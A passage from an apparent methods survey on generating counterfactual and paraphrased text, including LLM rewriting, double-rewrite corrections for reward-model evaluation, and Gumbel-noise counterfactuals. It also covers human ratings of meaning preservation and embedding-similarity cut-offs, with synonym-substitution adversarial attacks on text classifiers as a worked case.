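### Masking words and filling the gaps

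Human editing is slow and expensive. Kaushik and colleagues' workers spent about five minutes on each review, and the study paid out $10,778 in total. Infilling methods replace the editor with a language model that guesses missing words. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2023), in *TIGTEC*, do this in a loop:

1. Rank the words by how much they contribute to a classifier's prediction.
2. Hide one of the most important words and have a language model propose likely replacements.
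3. Give each candidate a cost, which is lower if the classifier moves towards the desired class and if the text stays close to the original.
4. Accept candidates that change the prediction by a clear margin, and continue from the cheapest of the others.

The cost of a candidate *x* is

$$\text{cost}(x) = -\big(p(\text{desired class} \mid x) - \alpha\, d(x, x_0)\big), \qquad d = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{cosine similarity})$$

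where $x_0$ is the original text and α sets the importance of staying close to it. Suppose one candidate reaches the desired class with probability 0.75 and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the original, while another has a probability of 0.72 and a similarity of 0.9. Their distances are 0.2 and 0.05. With α = 1 the costs are −0.55 and −0.67, so the second candidate wins. With α = 0.1 they are −0.73 and −0.715, and the first one wins.

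The distance also depends on the embedding. Bhan and colleagues warn against careless use of the classifier's own embeddings. A sentiment classifier places texts with the same sentiment close together whatever they are about, so a change of topic could look like a small edit.

Other systems differ in how they choose and fill the gaps. *MiCE*, which the survey *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (2022) describes, fine-tunes a model to fill gaps to fit a given label, then searches for how much of the text to mask. *Polyjuice* is a language model trained to carry out named operations such as negation or deletion, optionally at places the user has blanked out. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) ran Polyjuice 16 times per text and kept the best candidate, but some outputs still contained blank markers.

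These searches pose a more serious problem for measuring an effect, because several of them keep only the alternatives that change the outcome. In the witness example, Bhan and colleagues' rule with two classes and a margin of 0.2 would require the chance of a "not guilty" verdict to be at least 0.7. Only "lying" qualifies, so *q* puts all its weight on it and the effect is +0.40, larger than under either weighting in the table. This kind of search can show which change is enough to alter a verdict, but not how much the sentence matters on average, because it uses the outcome to choose the comparison.

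### Rewriting with a language model

The simplest automatic method is to ask a language model to change one attribute and nothing else. This takes little effort and works for attributes that no single word carries, such as politeness. But the model may change the attribute too much. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) had models alter the details of a case so that their own prediction would change, in tasks on income, house prices and heart disease. OpenAI's o3 always succeeded, but its changes were larger than needed, on average by 16%, 42% and 50% of the data's range in the three tasks. Across models, only 2.89% of the answers were the smallest change that would have worked. Asking explicitly for minimal changes helped, but no model found the smallest one more than 32% of the time.

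These tasks have a known smallest change because they consist of a few numbers. Free text doesn't, so *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) treats minimality as closeness to the original, without assuming that no smaller edit exists. One of its measures divides the edit distance by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from one. By this measure, replacing "certain" with "unsure" is about as small an edit as replacing it with "lying", although the two replacements have very different effects on the verdict.

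A rewrite may also make unintended changes. *VoirDire* (2026), which studies models that grade answers, rewrites an answer in ways that shouldn't affect its grade. It attributes the resulting change in grade to four sources: the intended change, an accidental change in the answer's quality, any other unintended change, and noise in the grading. The experimenter wants to measure only the effect of the first, but sees only the sum of all four. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers judged 81.8% of a sample of rewritten claims consistent with the originals, though they often disagreed. The share ranged from 74.5% to 90.0% depending on the kind of rewriting.

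Checking the rewrites with another model removes only some of the faulty ones, since the judges in Kaliutau's audit approved more of the altered passages when the surrounding prose had also changed. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a perfect textual counterfactual as intractable and treats rewrites as approximations. If that is right, the experimenter needs a way to correct for errors in the rewrites.

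### Rewriting the rewrite

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a correction. The paper studies reward models, which score responses numerically and are widely used to train language models. It aims to measure how much an attribute such as length or positive sentiment changes the score.

A naive estimate compares the average score of responses that have the attribute with that of responses that don't. If the negative reviews in a collection also contain more typos, this estimate mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of typos. Rewriting each response once to change the attribute keeps the topic the same. But the rewriting model, GPT-4o, tends to correct typos even when told to change nothing else, so the original may have typos that the rewrite lacks. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite the text a second time to restore the attribute, and compare the two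 rewrites. Both have corrected spelling, so the difference between their scores no longer includes the effect of correcting typos.

They illustrate this with an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. One review begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scores −7.6. The first rewrite begins "Great to see some of my favorite stars" and scores −5.6. The second restores "It was" and gets the same score as the first. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero.

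To see why the errors cancel, let *W* be the target attribute, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Let *Z* stand for everything the rewriter never changes, such as the topic, and ξ for everything it might change, such as spelling. Assume that the score is a sum of two parts, $f(W,Z) + g(\xi)$. For an original that has the attribute, the comparisons are

$$\text{single rewrite: } f(1,Z) - f(0,Z) + g(\xi) - g(\xi')$$

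$$\text{double rewrite: } f(1,Z) - f(0,Z) + g(\xi'') - g(\xi')$$

where ξ′ and ξ″ are the changeable features after the first and second rewrites. The wanted effect is $f(1,Z) - f(0,Z)$. If both rewrites draw their changeable features from the same distribution, $g(\xi'')$ and $g(\xi')$ are equal on average and cancel. The original's ξ comes from a different distribution, so the error in the single rewrite remains.

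Writing $\text{Re}(y,w)$ for a rewrite of response *y* that sets the attribute to *w*, and *R* for the score, the estimate for the $n_1$ responses that start with the attribute is

$$\widehat{\text{ATT}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1}\Big[R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,0),1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y_i,0)\big)\Big]$$

The estimate for the $n_0$ responses that start without it is

$$\widehat{\text{ATU}} = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0}\Big[R\big(\text{Re}(y_i,1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,1),0)\big)\Big]$$

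The overall effect is the average of the two effects, weighted by $n_1$ and $n_0$. The two can differ because making a helpful response unhelpful may lower the outcome by a different amount than making an unhelpful response helpful raises it.

The method assumes first that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This assumption fails if GPT-4o fixes typos when making a review positive but not when making it negative. It also fails if each pass makes the prose more polished, because the second rewrite would then be more polished than the first. The second assumption is that the score is a sum, so that typos change the score by the same amount in positive and negative reviews. Reber and colleagues prove that under these conditions the estimates are correct on average and converge on the true effect as the sample grows. They present the proof only as evidence that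 the approach can work, and rely on experiments to show that it works in practice.

In the first experiment, they added typos only to reviews that start with a vowel. As the share of misspelled words rose, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero, where the true effect should be.

The second experiment replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and estimated the effect of length, which should also be about zero. As the researchers resampled the reviews until all the positive ones were long and all the negative ones short, the naive estimate changed greatly. The single rewrite stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and the double rewrite remained steady. The third test estimated the effect of helpfulness. Its true value was unknown, but it should not have depended on how often helpful responses were also complex.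 The naive estimate rose with that correlation, while both rewriting methods stayed roughly constant, with the double rewrite varying less.

For several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite, and smaller effects of sentiment. Part of these models' apparent tendency to score long answers higher may therefore come from the test data. The correct effects are unknown in these comparisons, so they show only that the choice of method matters. The evidence for the double rewrite comes from the controlled tests. The double rewrite is also affordable, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

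The drawback of this correction is that it leaves the original response out of the comparison. One response in the data was a request to clarify what "task rabbit" meant. When asked to make it more positive, GPT-4o instead explained the service Task Rabbit, and the second rewrite was a less positive explanation. The single-rewrite comparison gives a difference of 0.031, which includes the effect of switching from asking to answering. The double-rewrite comparison gives 0.014, but this is the effect of sentiment in an explanation that was never in the data.

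Rewriting twice can't help when the attribute doesn't apply to the text. In one case, a neutral question about folding clothes became one about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues look for such cases by reading samples, and use only data in which the attribute makes sense throughout. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), the procedure itself checks whether the attribute applies to a response and finds the relevant passage before asking for an edit.

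### Letting the model write its own alternatives

If a model wrote the original sentence, the experimenter can have it continue again from just before that sentence, as Bogdan and colleagues do. The alternatives are then on-policy, meaning that the model could plausibly have written them there. Suppose a model writing the case summary produces "certain", the original, in 50% of new attempts, "unsure" in 40% and "lying" in 10%. Dropping the copies of the original and rescaling the rest gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first weighting in the table, and an effect of +0.24. Keeping the copies reduces the effect to +0.12, so the rule for what counts as a copy is part of *q*.

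With this choice of *q*, the experiment measures how much the sentence matters compared with what the model would otherwise have written. It also avoids inserting text that the model would not have produced, to which it may respond differently. But the experimenter can't choose the contrast. Sampling will not show what a video would add unless the model happens to write "certain and had a video". Rare alternatives are also easy to miss, since a sentence with a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 attempts.

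### Keeping the sampling noise fixed

New samples show what a model tends to write under changed conditions, but not what a particular text would have been under them, because each sample also brings new random choices. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by changing the model while keeping the randomness fixed.

Their method samples words with a standard technique called the Gumbel-max trick. For each possible next word, the program adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, to the logarithm of the word's probability. It then writes the word with the highest total. This selects each word with exactly its original probability, and all the randomness is in the added numbers, which the program can reuse. In the invented example below, a researcher has altered a model so that it favors "unsure"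 after "The witness was".

| Word | Noise | Original probability | Original total | Altered probability | Altered total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| certain | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.2 | −0.71 |
| unsure | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.62 | 0.6 | −0.21 |
| lying | 1.0 | 0.1 | −1.30 | 0.2 | −0.61 |

The original model writes "certain", and the altered model with the same noise writes "unsure". With new noise, the altered model would write "certain" or "lying" 40% of the time.

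We don't know which noise produced an existing text, so Ravfogel and colleagues draw noise that is consistent with it. At each position, they draw a total (the model's score plus noise) for the observed word, then draw lower totals for all the other words, and subtract the model's scores to recover the noise. Many noise values fit the same text, so this still gives a distribution over counterfactuals, but a narrower one than new sampling would give.

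They used the method to test how precisely researchers can alter a model. One edit was meant to make GPT-2 XL place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. The editing technique was the most precise they tested, but even unrelated sentences, which should have stayed the same, differed from their counterfactuals by an edit distance of 10–15%. In sentences about the Louvre, other facts changed along with the city. One sentence said Bernard le Gendre founded it in 1308, while the counterfactual said Pope Hadrian was involved in 1108. Someone who used such pairs to test how readers respond to the city would also be changing the founder and the date.

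The method also assumes a particular sampling procedure, and no experiment on the model can test that assumption. Other procedures give each word the same probability as the Gumbel version does, both before and after an alteration, but imply different counterfactuals. Ravfogel and colleagues chose the Gumbel version because it is simple and has precedents in research on human choice.

McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, apply the idea to rewriting. They recover noise from a student's essay, ask the model for a version that would earn a different score, and reuse the noise, multiplied by a setting β, to keep the new version similar. With the trained model, reusing the noise on short summaries raised similarity to the original from 0.324 to 0.391 and slightly lowered agreement with the intended score, from 0.688 to 0.668. On longer essays, similarity rose from 0.224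 to 0.477, but agreement fell from 0.608 to 0.404. They caution that students don't write by sampling words from a language model, so the recovered noise is only a stand-in for how the essay came about.

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) fix the randomness earlier, in the facts behind the text. They object that human edits like those in *CEBaB* only approximate the true counterfactual, because nobody knows the process that produced the original reviews. So they write their own process, in which a set of equations determines each fact in, say, a CV from other facts and random noise. A language model then turns the facts into text, using a fixed template and author persona and with its own randomness switched off. To produce a counterfactual, they change one fact, recompute everything that depends on it and have the model write the text again.

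The counterfactual is then exact, but only for synthetic texts that come from the same equations. Unlike a minimal edit, it can also change attributes that depend on the one being changed. If the equations make job seniority depend on education, raising a candidate's education may raise the seniority too. The measured effect then includes both changes, much like the natural effect that Lin and colleagues describe. *Text-Transport* (2023) prefers natural effects, on the grounds that optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion and would be hard to interpret without it.

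### Fixing the meaning instead of the noise

Reusing noise word by word can preserve the token a model chose rather than what the token meant. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, describe a model playing an adventure game in which it meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. The experimenter asks what it would have done if it had met a lion, in a scene where option 2 is to face the animal. The noise recovered from the bear scene favors the token "2", so reusing it makes the model more likely to face the lion because it hid from the bear.

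Their solution is to classify each action by what it means, here as cautious or courageous. The program first infers the randomness behind the observed class, then uses it to predict the class in the new scene. Finally, it draws an action from the model's distribution for that scene, weighting each action's probability by how well the action fits the predicted class. Suppose the model gives options 1, 2 and 3 in the lion scene probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and only option 2 is courageous. If the predicted class is certain to be "cautious", the probabilities become 0.6, 0 and 0.4.

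Pona and colleagues compared the two approaches on 250 short biographies, after altering GPT-2 XL to write about women instead of men. The most probable profession changed in 40% of cases with word-level noise, and in 4% when they classified the texts by profession and carried the profession over. Pronouns shifted similarly under both methods, so preserving the profession did not undo the intended change. In a second test, they changed one word of a prompt and tracked the emotion in the continuation. The emotion changed in 32% of cases with word-level noise and in 2% with their method.

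These gains follow partly from the method's design, since it selects texts for the same property that the test measures. The results were weaker when a language model chose the categories. In the emotion test, the category then changed in 27% of cases, compared with 54% for word-level noise. The categories also have to suit the experiment. If they are too broad, the counterfactual may lose details that matter, and if they are too narrow, they become hard to interpret. For the witness sentence, the categories "reliable" and "unreliable" would group "unsure" with "lying", although one leads to a guilty verdict twice as often as the other.

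## Asking people whether two sentences mean the same

A researcher has to check whether her replacement sentences changed the meaning, however she produced them. Programs can compare thousands of pairs, but she first needs to know how far to trust them, usually by comparing their results with people's judgments on a sample. Collecting those judgments can be cheap. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) paid online workers 6 cents per rating, so ten ratings for each of 100 pairs cost $60. But people's answers depend heavily on the question they are asked.

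### Wording the question

Much of the evidence comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. A common attack swaps words for supposed synonyms until a classifier's output changes. These researchers need the meaning to stay the same, as do experimenters who write control paraphrases.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced an attack called TextFooler. Raters judged whether each altered text was similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the original. Scoring these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0 gave an average of 0.91 for film reviews. Morris and colleagues instead asked raters how much they agreed that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The film reviews altered by TextFooler averaged 3.37, which is 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

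The wording may not explain the whole gap, because the two studies attacked different classifiers and used different scales. But there is good reason to expect it to have an effect. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two texts similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. "The witness was certain" and "The witness was uncertain" have the same topic and grammar and nearly the same words, so a rater could reasonably call them similar, but nobody would say that the change preserved the meaning.

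If the experiment has a target attribute, raters need a separate question about it. For the patient vignette, one question would be whether the edit changed the patient's gender, and another whether it changed anything else.

### Choosing a scale

A yes-or-no question is the simplest, but a graded scale lets the researcher decide later how close in meaning two sentences must be to count as the same. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposes a six-level scale. The table illustrates it with invented replacements for "Let me check this by converting the number to decimal."

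| Score | Relation between the sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Essentially the same meaning, both well formed | "I'll verify this by turning the number into decimal form." |
| 4 | Essentially the same meaning, but some phrasing is unnatural | "Let me do a checking of this by number-to-decimal converting." |
| 3 | Same key information, different details | "Let me check this by converting the number to decimal, starting with 6 × 16⁴." |
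| 2 | Some key information differs | "Let me check this by converting the number to binary." |
| 1 | Same topic, different meaning | "Decimal numbers use ten digits." |
| 0 | Completely different meaning, or one sentence is meaningless | "The area of a circle is π times the radius squared." |

An experimenter could treat pairs that score 4 or 5 as paraphrases and pairs that score 2 or less as real alternatives, and drop pairs that score 3. Some pairs are still hard to score. For example, "I don't need to check this by converting the number to decimal" could get a 2 because one key detail differs, or a 1 because the meaning is opposite.

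The scale also mixes meaning with fluency at both ends. This suits Michel and colleagues, who wanted to rule out nonsense, but a model may react to clumsy phrasing even when the meaning is intact. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) had raters judge meaning and naturalness independently, after showing them worked examples based on a sentence about a committee voting to approve a budget. The examples included "On Tuesday, committee voted approval to budget", which keeps the meaning but isn't natural, and a fluent sentence in which the committee rejects the budget, which changes the meaning.

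Raters may also avoid the top of a scale. To check for this, *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) also had workers score pairs of identical texts. If identical texts average 4.6 out of 5, an average of 4.5 for a paraphrase is close to the highest score to expect.

### Context, training and number of raters

Raters should see the text before the sentence, because a replacement that usually keeps the meaning may change it in that context. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, tested an attack that takes synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary-like database. On a scale from 1 to 7, its word pairs averaged 3.83 when raters saw only the two words, but 2.70 when they saw them in a short passage. Many of the synonyms were related to the original word in a sense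 that didn't fit the passage.

Raters also need to see the surrounding text, because some sentences mean the same thing only in context. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen, 2024) studies such pairs in news interviews, where a host rephrases a guest's "I know they are cruel" as "You know they are cruel". For a sentence in a reasoning trace, the rater should probably see the problem and all the reasoning up to that sentence, since the model has that text when it continues. The display should highlight the change, because people comparing two long texts may not look for small differences.

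Raters rely on intuition when instructions are short, but fewer people will take part if they have to read a long manual. Wegmann and colleagues chose a 15-minute training in which people had to classify examples correctly before they could continue. Only 49% of those who finished it passed. An easier safeguard is to mix in sentence pairs with known answers, as *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* did to check that its annotators had understood the task.

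Closer decisions need more raters. Suppose individual ratings of a pair have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The standard error of the average is then about 0.7 with three raters and 0.4 with ten, so even ten raters can't reliably tell a pair that deserves 3.8 from one that deserves 4. Averages over many pairs are much more precise.

Wegmann and colleagues collected more ratings for the pairs that raters disagreed on. Each pair in their main sets got at least three ratings, and they added more, up to 15, while the entropy of the answers was above 0.8. Entropy measures how divided the answers are, from 0 when all raters agree to 1 when they split evenly. A 2–1 split has an entropy of 0.92, so the pair goes to more raters, while a 4–1 split has an entropy of 0.72, so rating stops.

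### Calibrating a cut-off to human ratings

Morris and colleagues used ratings to test two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, whose developers had said the attacks preserved meaning. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 altered texts that had fooled the classifier and collected ten ratings of each. Raters saw the two versions side by side in random order, with the differences highlighted. To count as preserving meaning, an attack needed an average rating of at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one review, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

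Both attacks already had automatic checks on meaning. TextFooler allowed a swap only if the embeddings of the two words had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and it set a minimum similarity for the whole texts too. Morris and colleagues looked for cut-offs that matched people's judgments:

1. They showed raters pairs of words, asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and grouped the answers by cosine similarity. From these they chose a word cut-off of 0.9.
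2. With that cut-off in place, they generated altered texts at sentence cut-offs of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99.
3. They collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per cut-off. Raters agreed on average that the texts produced at 0.98 preserved the meaning, so they chose that value.

They then ran TextFooler's search again with the new cut-offs and a grammar checker.

| Dataset | Average rating before | Average rating after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
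|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI entailment pairs | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI entailment pairs | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Success fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset. The grammar checker caused little of the drop, since removing it raised success on the short film reviews only from 10.6% to 11.6%. Removing the sentence cut-off raised it to 28.7%, and removing the word cut-off to 52.9%.

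A loose definition of "same meaning" had therefore produced much of the reported success. It had also distorted the comparison between attacks. TextFooler's developers had reported that it succeeded more often than GeneticAttack. But when Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same rules, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose rules and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones.

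When a replacement changes a sentence's meaning, whether the classifier's new label is a mistake depends on the task. One attack replaced "hardly memorable" with "just memorable" in a negative review, and the classifier labeled the result positive, which is understandable. Another changed a film's "clever bits" to "clever smithereens", which garbles the meaning but doesn't justify changing the label from negative to positive. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, people's labels for the altered film reviews matched those of the originals 92% of the time. Someone who only needs the sentiment to stay the same could accept many examples that fail a test of meaning.

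### What later studies found

Later work confirmed that many of these substitutions change the meaning. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that four widely used substitution methods produce many words that are ungrammatical or change the meaning. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), meaning preservation averaged 2.11 on a scale from 1 to 4, with individual attacks averaging from 1.7 to 2.67.

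Hauser and colleagues estimated that only 1% to 4% of successful attacks preserve meaning. They rated single substitutions and counted one as valid if its average was at least 5 out of 7, "somewhat agree". Since an attack usually changes several words, they calculated the share of valid attacks as

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\,v^i$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of attacks that change *i* words and *v* is the share of valid substitutions. For TextFooler *v* was 0.24, so an attack that changes two words has a 6% chance of being valid, and one that changes three has a 1.4% chance. The formula assumes that substitutions are independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate generous, but it could also be too low. If some texts are easier to reword than others, valid substitutions will cluster in those texts.

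Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, had five people rate whole texts instead. On Yelp reviews, TextFooler's attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 7.2% of attempts both succeeded and kept the meaning. On short film reviews, the figures were 96.4% and 41.5%. The 7.2% and 41.5% are probably too high, because the raters judged whether the texts had "similar meaning" and an average rating at the middle of the scale counted as keeping the meaning.

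The film-review figures also suggest that the strict cut-offs reject too much. When Herel and colleagues used the stricter attack with the same sentence encoder, it succeeded only 0.3% of the time, although under the looser rules, 41.5% of attempts had produced examples that people accepted. Hauser and colleagues explain how this happens. Morris and colleagues set the cut-off at the similarity where raters agree on average, but pairs with the same similarity can get very different ratings. If five pairs are rated 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2, their average is 3.8, so a cut-off that requires an average of 4 discards three good pairs along with two bad ones.

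The drop in attack success therefore doesn't measure how many examples were invalid. Classifiers are also still weak under a strict standard, since *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) found that people can write many word substitutions that fool a classifier and keep the meaning.

Calibrating a cut-off requires counting both the good paraphrases it rejects and the bad ones it accepts. Michel and colleagues compared human ratings with chrF, a score based on shared sequences of characters. Of the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5, 90% scored above 78. A cut-off of 78 would keep most good paraphrases, but we also need to know how many bad ones score above 78 before choosing it. Like Morris and colleagues' cut-off of 0.98, the result applies only to similar edits and the same measure.

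### When raters disagree

People disagree more than usual when they judge paraphrases. In *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), raters scored several kinds of generated text, and an index of their agreement was 0.84 overall but only 0.70 to 0.77 for paraphrases. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes 500 pairs of questions that the same four people rated from −5 to 5. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", the ratings were −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average, 1.25, is more than two points from any of the four ratings.

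Some disagreement is error, and *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find it in entailment judgments. Four annotators labeled 500 pairs and explained each label. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the labels and explanations without names and judged whether each explanation made sense. For one pair, they had to decide whether a price that "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" implies that newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator had answered yes, but all four later rejected that answer.

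Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who gave it still stands by it. By this standard, 37.6% of the pairs had at least one error. Removing the explanations that annotators rejected on second reading raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The pairs still had 1.5 different labels on average, so error explains only part of the disagreement. Earlier annotators had already disagreed about all these pairs, so an ordinary sample would probably contain fewer errors.

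Other pairs are ambiguous. In one of Wegmann and colleagues' interviews, a guest says that maybe the money will help, and the host replies, "It can't hurt, let's put it that way." The host may be agreeing, or may doubt that the money will do any good. Nine of 20 raters called the reply a paraphrase. Adding raters would give a more precise estimate of this split but wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, so it is better to rewrite the sentence when the experiment allows it.

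Raters also apply different standards. According to *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), some people accept a small, plausible addition as implied while others reject it, and some are swayed by shared words. These habits are stable. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) analyzed the paraphrase ratings that Leonardelli and colleagues describe. One rater gave low scores to 59.2% of the pairs, while another gave high scores to 79.2%. The average difference between any two raters ranged from 1.52 to 4.17 points. If different people rate the gender swaps and the control paraphrases, a difference between the two sets may come from the raters, so the same people should rate both.

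Researchers often settle disagreements between raters with a rule. Michel and colleagues sent disputed pairs to a third rater, as did *Say It Another Way* (2025), which found synonym substitutions especially subjective. This gives each pair one label but hides which pairs people disagreed about, and those pairs can determine the result. Suppose an experimenter has 100 control paraphrases. All ten raters accept 60 of them, and the model changes its answer on 6 of those (10%). The raters split evenly on the other 40, and the model changes its answer on 14 of those (35%).

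| Rule for including a paraphrase | Paraphrases | Changed answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raters accept it | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| At least half accept it | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Weighted by the share who accept it | 80 | 13 | 16% |

If swapping the patient's gender changes the answer 15% of the time, the swap has more effect than rewording under the first rule and less under the other two. The experimenter should report that the result depends on the rule, which she can do only if she has kept every individual rating.

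## Using embedding distance and a cut-off

Human raters are too slow for an experiment with thousands of replacement sentences. Many researchers instead compute the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original sentence and its replacement, and count the meaning as different if the similarity is below a cut-off. This takes little compute and gives the same result every time. But the similarity also depends on topic and wording, which often stay nearly the same when the meaning is reversed, so a replacement with the opposite meaning can score above the cut-off.

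### How an encoder arrives at its score

*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) builds an encoder from BERT, a language model that turns each token into a list of numbers. The encoder averages these lists to get one list for the sentence, called its embedding. If a sentence had three tokens with the lists (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2), its embedding would be (1, 1). Without further training, these averages are a poor guide to meaning. Across seven datasets, the similarities between them had an average rank correlation of 0.55 with human ratings, while averages of older word vectors reached 0.61.

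Reimers and Gurevych therefore passed pairs of sentences through two copies of the network and trained it to predict from the two embeddings whether the first sentence entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither. This raised the correlation to 0.75. The method is also much faster than using BERT on its own, which has to process both sentences of a pair together. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes nearly 50 million comparisons and about 65 hours with BERT alone, but about 5 seconds with embeddings.

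Many newer encoders learn by contrast. The developer collects pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, and processes them in batches. For each question, the encoder should score the right answer above all the others in the batch. As *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains, a batch of *B* pairs thus supplies *B* − 1 wrong answers for free. Training reduces a loss of this form:

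$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the first text of pair *i* and the second text of pair *j*, and τ is the temperature setting. Suppose τ is 0.05, the correct partner scores 0.8, and two other texts in the batch score 0.2 and 0.1. The loss is then about 0.000007, so training barely changes the embeddings. If the batch also contained a negation of the partner that scored 0.75, the loss would be about 0.31, and training would move the negation's embedding away from the first text's. But a random batch rarely contains the negation. The other texts are usually about something else, so topic and vocabulary are enough to identify the partner.

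Some developers add hard negatives, which are wrong answers that resemble the right one. *SimCSE* (2021) uses contradictions written by people, which raised its benchmark score from 84.9 to 86.2. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) uses search results within a certain range of ranks. These results tend to share the query's topic without answering it, but they don't necessarily contradict the right answer.

*Thought Anchors* uses the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which was trained by contrastive learning within batches, according to a copy of its model card, Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2*. Its training data contained more than a billion pairs, according to the Sentence Transformers documentation page *Pretrained Models*.

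Cosine similarity then combines everything the encoder has learned into one number. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, writes it as a sum with one term for each position in the two lists:

$$\cos(a,b) = \sum_k \frac{a_k\, b_k}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Suppose two sentence embeddings have equal length, with 90% of the squared length reflecting topic and wording and 10% reflecting stance. If the sentences match on topic and wording but take opposite stances, their cosine similarity is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Real embeddings don't divide this neatly, but the example shows how sentences with opposite stances can get a high similarity score.

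The ratings that developers use to test encoders do little to penalize high similarity between a sentence and its negation. Cao points out that the usual scale describes how much topic and detail two texts share, and has no level for negation. In an example from *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025), the encoder MPNet gives "Global warming is real" a similarity of 0.78 to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" and 0.81 to "Global warming is a hoax."

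Scores are also less reliable on material unlike the training data. Reimers and Gurevych tested their encoder on arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, where two arguments counted as similar only if they made the same claim for the same reason. The correlation with human ratings was 0.74 when the training data covered all three topics, but 0.51 on a topic left out of training. Steps in a mathematical argument may be similarly difficult, since two steps can reach the same conclusion in different ways.

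### Choosing the cut-off

The simplest cut-off is a fixed number, often the default in a software package. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found that LlamaIndex, a library for building applications on language models, uses 0.8 to decide whether an answer is correct. LangChain, a similar library, uses 0.95 to decide whether a document is redundant. Across nine programs whose code Frias read, the cut-offs ranged from 0.30 to 0.95.

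The same similarity score can mean different things under different encoders. Cao compared encoders on pairs that people had rated 0 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 means complete equivalence. Most encoders scored these pairs between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 encoders scored them between 0.6 and 1. A cut-off of 0.8 would label nearly all these pairs "different" under most encoders, but could label many of them "same" under E5.

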